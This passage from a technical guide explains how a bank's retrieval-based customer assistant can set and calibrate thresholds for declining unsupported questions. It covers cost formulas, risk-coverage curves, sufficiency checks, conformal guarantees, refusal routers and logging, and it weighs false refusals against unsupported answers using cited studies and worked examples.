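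The most direct evidence on partially related questions comes from the T5 experiment, where training on random passages did not carry over to them at all, but training on closely matched passages did. The unanswerable questions in *Divide-Then-Align* also came with related passages, because a retriever had chosen the passages. But none of these studies trained a model on one company's pages and tested it on another's, or tested it after the pages had changed. If a bank trains its assistant before launching a travel card, the assistant may later decline questions that the new travel card page answers.

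### When training is worth the cost

The preference training in *Divide-Then-Align* took about six GPU hours, and 100 steps of reinforcement learning for *Abstain-R1* took about 20, so either would cost less than about $100 at typical rental prices. Most of the expense is in making and checking the examples, and in repeating the work when a bank changes models. Muhamed and colleagues concluded from RefusalBench that models can be trained to decline, but the bank still has to compare the gain from training with what a prompt can do. In Mohammadi's small pilot, an instruction alone removed most unsupported claims.

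A bank should therefore start with an instruction, a few examples in the prompt and a check on the passages. Training becomes worthwhile if the assistant still makes too many errors on the bank's test set and a larger model would be too slow or expensive, or would have to run outside the bank's systems. It also makes sense if the bank is fine-tuning the model anyway, because the extra examples can keep the model from losing its ability to decline. Training requires access to the model's weights or a training service from the supplier.

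The bank can use each question twice in the training data, once with the passage that answers it and once with the closest passages that don't. The passages should come from the bank's own retriever, so that the model trains on the kind of near misses it will receive in use. The target output is the answer in the first case and a refusal that names the missing fact in the second. Because the question is the same in both cases, the model can't use its wording to predict whether to decline. Some examples should also have two-part questions with passages that answer only one part, or the model may learn to decline a whole question when it could answer part of it.

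The results from *Divide-Then-Align* suggest starting with about 5,000 examples and trying several different proportions of refusals. The bank should keep whole topics out of training, such as all its mortgage pages, and use them to measure both unsupported answers and false refusals. If false refusals are much more common on those topics than on topics used in training, the assistant will probably decline too often when the bank adds pages on a new topic.

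## Setting thresholds and combining the checks

Whichever checks the bank uses, it has to set a minimum confidence for the assistant to answer. That minimum depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### The cost of a wrong answer

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, declining is worth 0, and a wrong or unsupported answer costs c points. The arithmetic is the same as for the benchmark penalties described earlier, so the assistant should answer only when p, its chance of being right, satisfies

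p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 4, the threshold is 0.8.

Kalai and colleagues thought it impractical to base a benchmark's penalty on real harm, because the harm depends on the application and its users. A bank knows its application, so it can estimate the harm and set a different penalty c for each subject if necessary. A wrong opening time might have a c of 1, which gives a threshold of 0.5. A wrong figure for the charge on repaying a mortgage early might have a c of 19, which gives a threshold of 0.95.

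Declining also has a downside if the customer then has to phone. If a refusal scores −d instead of 0, the threshold becomes (c − d)/(1 + c). With c = 4 and d = 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

The choice of penalty, c, can change which product looks better. Do Rosario and colleagues rescored the same answers from three commercial systems under several penalties. The systems were not told the penalties, so the scores reflect their ordinary behaviour.

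| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.925 | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.862 | 0.793 | 0.767 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.757 | 0.588 | 0.645 |

Gemini almost never declined, so it lost the most as the penalty rose. It falls behind CustomGPT.ai at a penalty of about 5.6, though the difference between them at a penalty of 4 was small enough to be due to chance.

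### Coverage and selective accuracy

Suppose the assistant drafts answers to ten test questions and a program ranks the drafts by confidence. Each row of the table shows the coverage (share of questions answered) and selective accuracy (share of given answers that are right) if the assistant gives that row's answer and all those above it. The numbers are invented.

| Confidence | Right? | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Score with c = 1 | Score with c = 4 |
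|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Yes | 10% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | Yes | 20% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.91 | Yes | 30% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.88 | No | 40% | 75% | 2 | −1 |
| 0.84 | Yes | 50% | 80% | 3 | 0 |
| 0.78 | Yes | 60% | 83% | 4 | 1 |
| 0.70 | No | 70% | 71% | 3 | −3 |
| 0.62 | Yes | 80% | 75% | 4 | −2 |
| 0.55 | No | 90% | 67% | 3 | −6 |
| 0.40 | No | 100% | 60% | 2 | −10 |

Risk is the share of given answers that are wrong, or 100% minus selective accuracy. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage, and here it goes from 0% risk at 10% coverage to 40% at full coverage. It is best to answer three questions when c = 4, and either six or eight when c = 1.

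A threshold of 0.8 would have let through five answers with a total score of 0, a result decided by a single error at a confidence of 0.88. The cost rule assumes that a confidence of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right, and ten questions are too few to test that. With several hundred questions, the curve of score against threshold is smoother, and the bank can choose the threshold with the best measured score.

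The rule applies to the least certain answers, not to the average. Zhu and colleagues tested SABER, their method based on internal activations, at many thresholds. With Llama 3.1 8B, a threshold of 0.05 gave 84.0% coverage with 27.1% of answers wrong, and a threshold of 0.30 gave 74.3% coverage with 21.0% wrong. The higher threshold removed answers to 9.7% of the questions, and about 74% of those answers were wrong. Even the last step, from 0.25 to 0.30, removed answers to 1.7% of the questions, and about 70% of those answers were wrong. When c is 4, removing a group of answers is worthwhile if more than 20% of them are wrong, so the best threshold is probably above 0.30. A bank that stopped raising the threshold once its overall accuracy reached 80% would still give many answers with less than an 80% chance of being right.

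If a score can't separate right answers from wrong ones, declining the lowest-scoring questions doesn't improve accuracy on the rest, so no threshold helps. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) reports that accuracy barely changed with an ordinary relevance model on questions with deliberately misleading evidence. With a model trained to judge whether the evidence was safe to rely on, accuracy rose from 52.6% when the system answered everything to 62.0% when it declined the least certain fifth and 78.0% when it declined half.

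The bank can also set a limit instead of a cost, such as attempting at least 95% of answerable questions, and choose the setting that declines the most unanswerable ones. Under that limit, Thakur and colleagues' best result for a model without retrieval was declining 21.0% of unanswerable questions. They report rates for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, so their results don't show what share of the attempted answers were right, unlike a risk-coverage curve.

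### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

A model's confidence may be a fair guide to whether its answer is right on questions like those it was trained or tuned on, but a poor guide on other questions. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and tested it on equal numbers of SQuAD questions and questions from another data set, such as news or trivia. All the questions had answers. When the model gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% of the time on the other questions. A single threshold therefore lets through too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions or blocks too many right answers to familiar ones.

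The researchers trained a separate model, called a calibrator, to predict when the first model would be wrong. Its seven inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and the first model's five highest probabilities. Its training data mixed SQuAD with a third data set, so it had examples of unfamiliar questions but none from the set used in the test. With the threshold set for 80% accuracy, the system answered 56% of questions using the calibrator and 48% using the raw probabilities. A perfect ranking would have let it answer 75%. The calibrator's advantage nearly vanished when all the questions came from one source, because the raw probabilities then ranked them well enough.

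The model in that study is old, but newer models are also overconfident. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the task.

A calibrator of this kind would not catch the question about the withdrawal fee. When Kamath and colleagues used theirs to identify the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, it scored 54.0, compared with 48.9 for giving every question the same label. The underlying model was trained only on questions with answers, so its probabilities reflect which piece of text fits best, even when none answers the question.

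### Combining confidence with a sufficiency check

A verdict on the passages adds information that confidence lacks. Joren and colleagues combined the two as follows:

1. A small rater model labels the passages sufficient or insufficient.
2. The generator rates its own answer. With open models, the researchers sampled 20 answers per question and had the model judge their correctness five times. With commercial models, they asked for the two likeliest answers and a probability for each, which was cheaper.
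3. A logistic regression, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, turns the label and the rating into one probability.
4. The system declines if the probability is below a threshold.

The regression has the form

probability = σ(a + b × confidence + s × label)

where the label is 1 for sufficient and 0 for insufficient, and σ again converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets a, b and s. Suppose they are −3, 4 and 1.5. An answer with a confidence of 0.8 then gets a probability of 0.85 if the passages are sufficient and 0.55 if they are not. With c = 4, the assistant would give the first answer and withhold the second.

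On HotPotQA, adding the label improved selective accuracy by more than 10% for Gemma 27B at the strictest settings, and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. It did not help Gemma on Musique, where the label's regression weight was zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, so low confidence probably identified most of the errors already.

This formula suits a general assistant better than a bank's, because high confidence can outweigh a verdict that the passages are insufficient. With the numbers above, a confidence of 1.0 gives a probability of 0.73 even when the passages lack the answer, which is enough to pass if c is 2. The bank should require a favourable verdict first and then apply a threshold to the remaining answers, as Qiu and colleagues do in SURE-RAG.

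### Two checks on 1,000 questions

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 questions and runs a distance screen followed by a sufficiency check. The screen passes 82% of in-domain questions, 76% of partially related ones and 14% of fully out-of-domain ones, the same rates as the loosest cut-off in the Harry Potter test. The check is right 93% of the time, like the best judge that Joren and colleagues tested.

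| Kind of question | Asked | Pass the screen | Pass both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 800 | 656 | 610 |
| Partially related | 150 | 114 | 8 |
| Fully out-of-domain | 50 | 7 | 0 or 1 |

The screen leaves 656 answerable questions and 121 others. The check then passes about 610 (93%) of the answerable questions and 8 (7%) of the others. Only 1.4% of the assistant's answers are unsupported, but it declines 190 questions that the help pages answer, so half of its refusals are false.

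The screen causes most of those false refusals and prevents few errors. Without it, the check would pass 744 in-domain questions and 14 others. Adding the screen prevents five or six unsupported answers but loses 134 good ones, so it is worthwhile only if c is above about 24. With c = 4, the check alone scores 744 − 4 × 14 = 688 points, and the two together score about 576.

A better screen, one that matched the first run of the Harry Potter test, would be worth adding whenever c is above about 2.4. In that run, which the researchers could not reproduce, the screen passed 96% of in-domain questions, 16% of partially related ones and no unrelated ones. A bank should therefore measure what the screen adds to the other check, and loosen or remove it if the gain is too small.

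#### When the assumptions fail

The figures of 610 and 8 depend mainly on the assumptions that the two checks make their mistakes independently and that the retriever found the answer to every in-domain question. They also depend on the check being equally accurate on both kinds of passages and on the generator reading sufficient passages correctly.

The screen and the sufficiency judge are unlikely to err independently, because the passage that gets the withdrawal fee question past the screen may also cause the judge to err. If the judge accepts 14 of the 200 questions it should reject, the screen could let through all 14, and it would then prevent no unsupported answers beyond those the judge already prevents.

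The table changes one assumption at a time and then the first three together. It uses the 91% retrieval rate from the Minecraft test described earlier and an invented 5% error rate for the generator.

| What changes | Right, supported answers | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 610 | 8 |
| The judge's wrong acceptances all pass the screen | 610 | 14 |
| The retriever finds the answer for 91% of in-domain questions | 555 | 13 |
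| The generator misreads 5% of sufficient passages | 580 | 39 |
| All three | 527 | 46 |

With all three changes, the score at c = 4 falls from about 576 to 344. Much of the drop comes from the generator's mistakes, which neither check can catch because both run before the generator writes its answer. The judge may also be less accurate on the bank's questions than on the 115 used to measure it. If it accepted 30% of partially related questions instead of 7%, about 34 of them would get through.

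#### A different mix of questions

The next table uses the original assumptions except for what customers ask. The last row might show the situation after the launch of a travel card that no help page describes.

| In-domain / partially related / fully out-of-domain | Supported answers | Unsupported answers | Share of answers that are unsupported | Share of refusals that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
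| 950 / 40 / 10 | 724 | 2 | 0.3% | 83% |
| 800 / 150 / 50 | 610 | 8 | 1.4% | 50% |
| 500 / 450 / 50 | 381 | 24 | 6.0% | 20% |

The system's error rate for each kind of question is the same in every row, but unsupported answers rise from one in 300 to one in 17. The bank therefore can't assume that a rate measured before the launch still holds afterwards.

### Statistical guarantees

Measured error can also be too low by luck, because a threshold that did well on 200 test questions may do worse on the next 200. Conformal prediction and risk control methods allow for this by using a set of labelled questions, called the calibration set, to choose a threshold that meets a stated error limit with a stated probability.

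*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version. For each possible threshold, it counts the answers the system would give on the calibration set and how many would be wrong. It then calculates the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the highest true error rate still reasonably consistent with those counts. The system uses the loosest threshold whose bound is below the limit.

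Suppose the bank wants to be 95% sure that no more than 5% of its answers are wrong.

| Threshold | Answers | Wrong | Measured error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| Medium | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Loose | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 5.2% |

The medium threshold is the loosest that qualifies. The loose one fails although its measured error rate is only 3.0%, because the true rate could plausibly be above 5%. Even with no errors, the bank would need 59 answers to show that the true rate is at most 5%, and 299 to show that it is at most 1%.

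Trying many thresholds increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck. Kotte handles this by starting with the strictest and stopping at the first failure. Two checks need two thresholds, and *BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) arranges the possible pairs in a grid. Testing begins with one pair and the whole permitted chance of a mistake, say 10%. When a pair passes, its share of that chance goes to the looser pairs next to it. The system then uses the passing pair that lets it answer the most questions. Over 100 random divisions of the data, the error exceeded the limit in fewer than 10%, as promised. The system answers from memory first and retrieves only when unsure, which a bank could not allow, but the same grid could be used to set the thresholds for a screen and a sufficiency score.

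#### The price in coverage

Some limits are out of reach without many refusals. Let μ be the error rate if the system answered everything, and α the highest error rate allowed among its answers. Kotte shows that the system must decline at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all questions. This minimum applies if every declined question would have received a wrong answer, which no real score achieves. In the example with 1,000 questions, 200 have no answer in the help pages, so μ is at least 20%. For a limit of 5%, the assistant must decline at least 0.15/0.95, or about 16%. Declining 158 of the 200 leaves 842 answers, 42 of them wrong, which is 5%.

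Real systems decline more often. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, set a 15% limit on wrong answers for two small models. On questions from conversations, 14.3% of the answers were wrong, but the models answered only 46.2% of the questions. On medical exam questions, 13.8% of the answers were wrong and the models answered 58.7% of the questions. Their method also gives a weaker guarantee than COIN, because it holds only as the calibration set becomes very large.

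*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that remove doubtful claims from a reply instead of declining the whole question. These methods could suit a question that the corpus covers only in part. But at strict settings the filter often removed every claim, and the usual measure counts an empty reply as perfectly factual. A bank should therefore also report how many replies still answer the question after filtering.

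#### When the guarantee lapses

These guarantees assume that the calibration questions and customers' questions are random draws from the same source. Many conformal methods need only a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability, which means that the two sets of questions, taken together, are equally likely to occur in any order. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) found that even exchangeability does not automatically hold for retrieval scores when the retriever returns a limited number of passages.

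The travel card launch breaks the condition. If the bank calibrates on the 800/150/50 mix, 1.4% of answers are unsupported, well below a limit of 5%. After the launch, 6.0% are unsupported, although the bank has changed neither the assistant nor its thresholds. The guarantee is also an average over all answers, so it doesn't limit errors on any one subject. It can't apply to partially related questions alone, because every direct answer to one is an error.

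Kotte applied thresholds calibrated on one data set to another, in cases where answering every question would exceed the error limit. Even with the threshold, the system exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each answer did not help with these abrupt changes, though it reportedly cut violations from 60% to 4% when the questions changed gradually. These results are hard to interpret because the adjustment, as printed, lowers the threshold after errors, which would make the system answer more. Any such adjustment also requires someone to check the answers.

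Chen and colleagues found that factuality could fall below its target when the calibration claims came from GPT-4 and the test claims from another model. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought factuality back to the target, but left many more replies empty.

### Learning when to refuse

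Instead of setting fixed thresholds, a bank could train a router, a small model that chooses an action for each question. *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nunepalli, 2026) tested this with five actions. Three retrieved 2, 5 or 10 passages and instructed the generator to answer only from them. The fourth retrieved five passages but used a less restrictive prompt, and the fifth refused without searching. Nunepalli recorded the result of every action on each training question, then trained routers to pick the action that scored best on a reward combining accuracy, cost, unsupported answers and refusals.

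When the reward stressed cost, the two routers refused 95.5% and 100% of 200 test questions. Nunepalli attributes this to a reward that made refusing attractive. But the routers also scored badly on that reward, averaging about −0.36 and −0.38, while always retrieving two passages with the strict prompt averaged −0.02 to −0.03. The routers had learned which action most often scored highest, and refusing may have scored slightly better on many questions but much worse on others. Giving more weight to questions where the best action led by a wide margin did not help, perhaps because the second-best action on an answerable question was usually another way of answering, so the margin did not reflect how much worse refusing would have been.

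When the reward stressed quality, the better router raised accuracy from 25.0% to 27.5% but used nearly 50% more tokens. The test used one small model and had no margins of error, so that gain could be due to chance. The bank should compare any router with its best fixed policy, and set a limit on false refusals during training. It would also have to record new results after changing the model, the prompt or the help pages, because the best action for a question may change with them.

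### What to log and when to reset the thresholds

For each question, the bank should record:

- the question, with personal details removed, and any earlier turns needed to understand it
- the passages retrieved, their scores and the passages that reached the generator
- the result of each check, the thresholds in force and the reply
- the versions of the help pages, models and prompt
- the reason for any refusal, and whether the customer rephrased the question or contacted staff.

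The text of the retrieved passages matters because their presence alone is little evidence that an answer is correct. In the tests by do Rosario and colleagues, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers to questions the corpus covered came with sources. Refusals were easier to diagnose, because the search had returned nothing in 258 of the 289 cases where the product declined a covered question.

The bank should rerun its test set and reset the thresholds after any change to the generator, the judge, the embedding model, the prompt or the method of splitting pages, and after any large change to the pages. It should also recalibrate when the drift test described earlier raises an alarm, or when staff find that the mix of questions has changed. Each month, staff can label a random sample of answers and a separate random sample of refusals. Complaints can't replace this labelling, because customers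 seldom know that an answer was unsupported or that a refusal was false.

#### Using declined questions

Some declined questions are worth a second attempt. Varshney and Baral (2023), in *Post-Abstention*, tried rewording the question, using a second model to reconsider the most likely answers, and offering several answers to a person. At one threshold, their very small model answered 56.2% of SQuAD questions, and 18.0% of those answers were wrong. Reconsidering the ten most likely answers raised coverage to 63.7% and the error rate to 19.2%. Lowering the threshold to reach the same coverage would have raised the error rate to 20.2%. The bank should make the same comparison before it adds a second search, since a retry is useful only if it produces fewer errors than a lower threshold at the same coverage.

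The remaining refusals can show where the help pages have gaps. A program can group them by the similarity of their embeddings and list the largest groups for the staff who maintain the pages. The staff should search the existing pages for an answer before writing a new one, because many refusals may be false, as half were in the example with 1,000 questions. If 40 customers asked about the travel card and no page covers it, the staff should add one.

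Gaps can also be hidden among the questions the assistant answered, so the monthly sample of answers should include questions on new products. When the bank publishes the page on the travel card, it should relabel the test questions about that card as in-domain and add customers' wordings from the log. It should then retest questions about the older cards, since the new page may rank above the pages that answer them.
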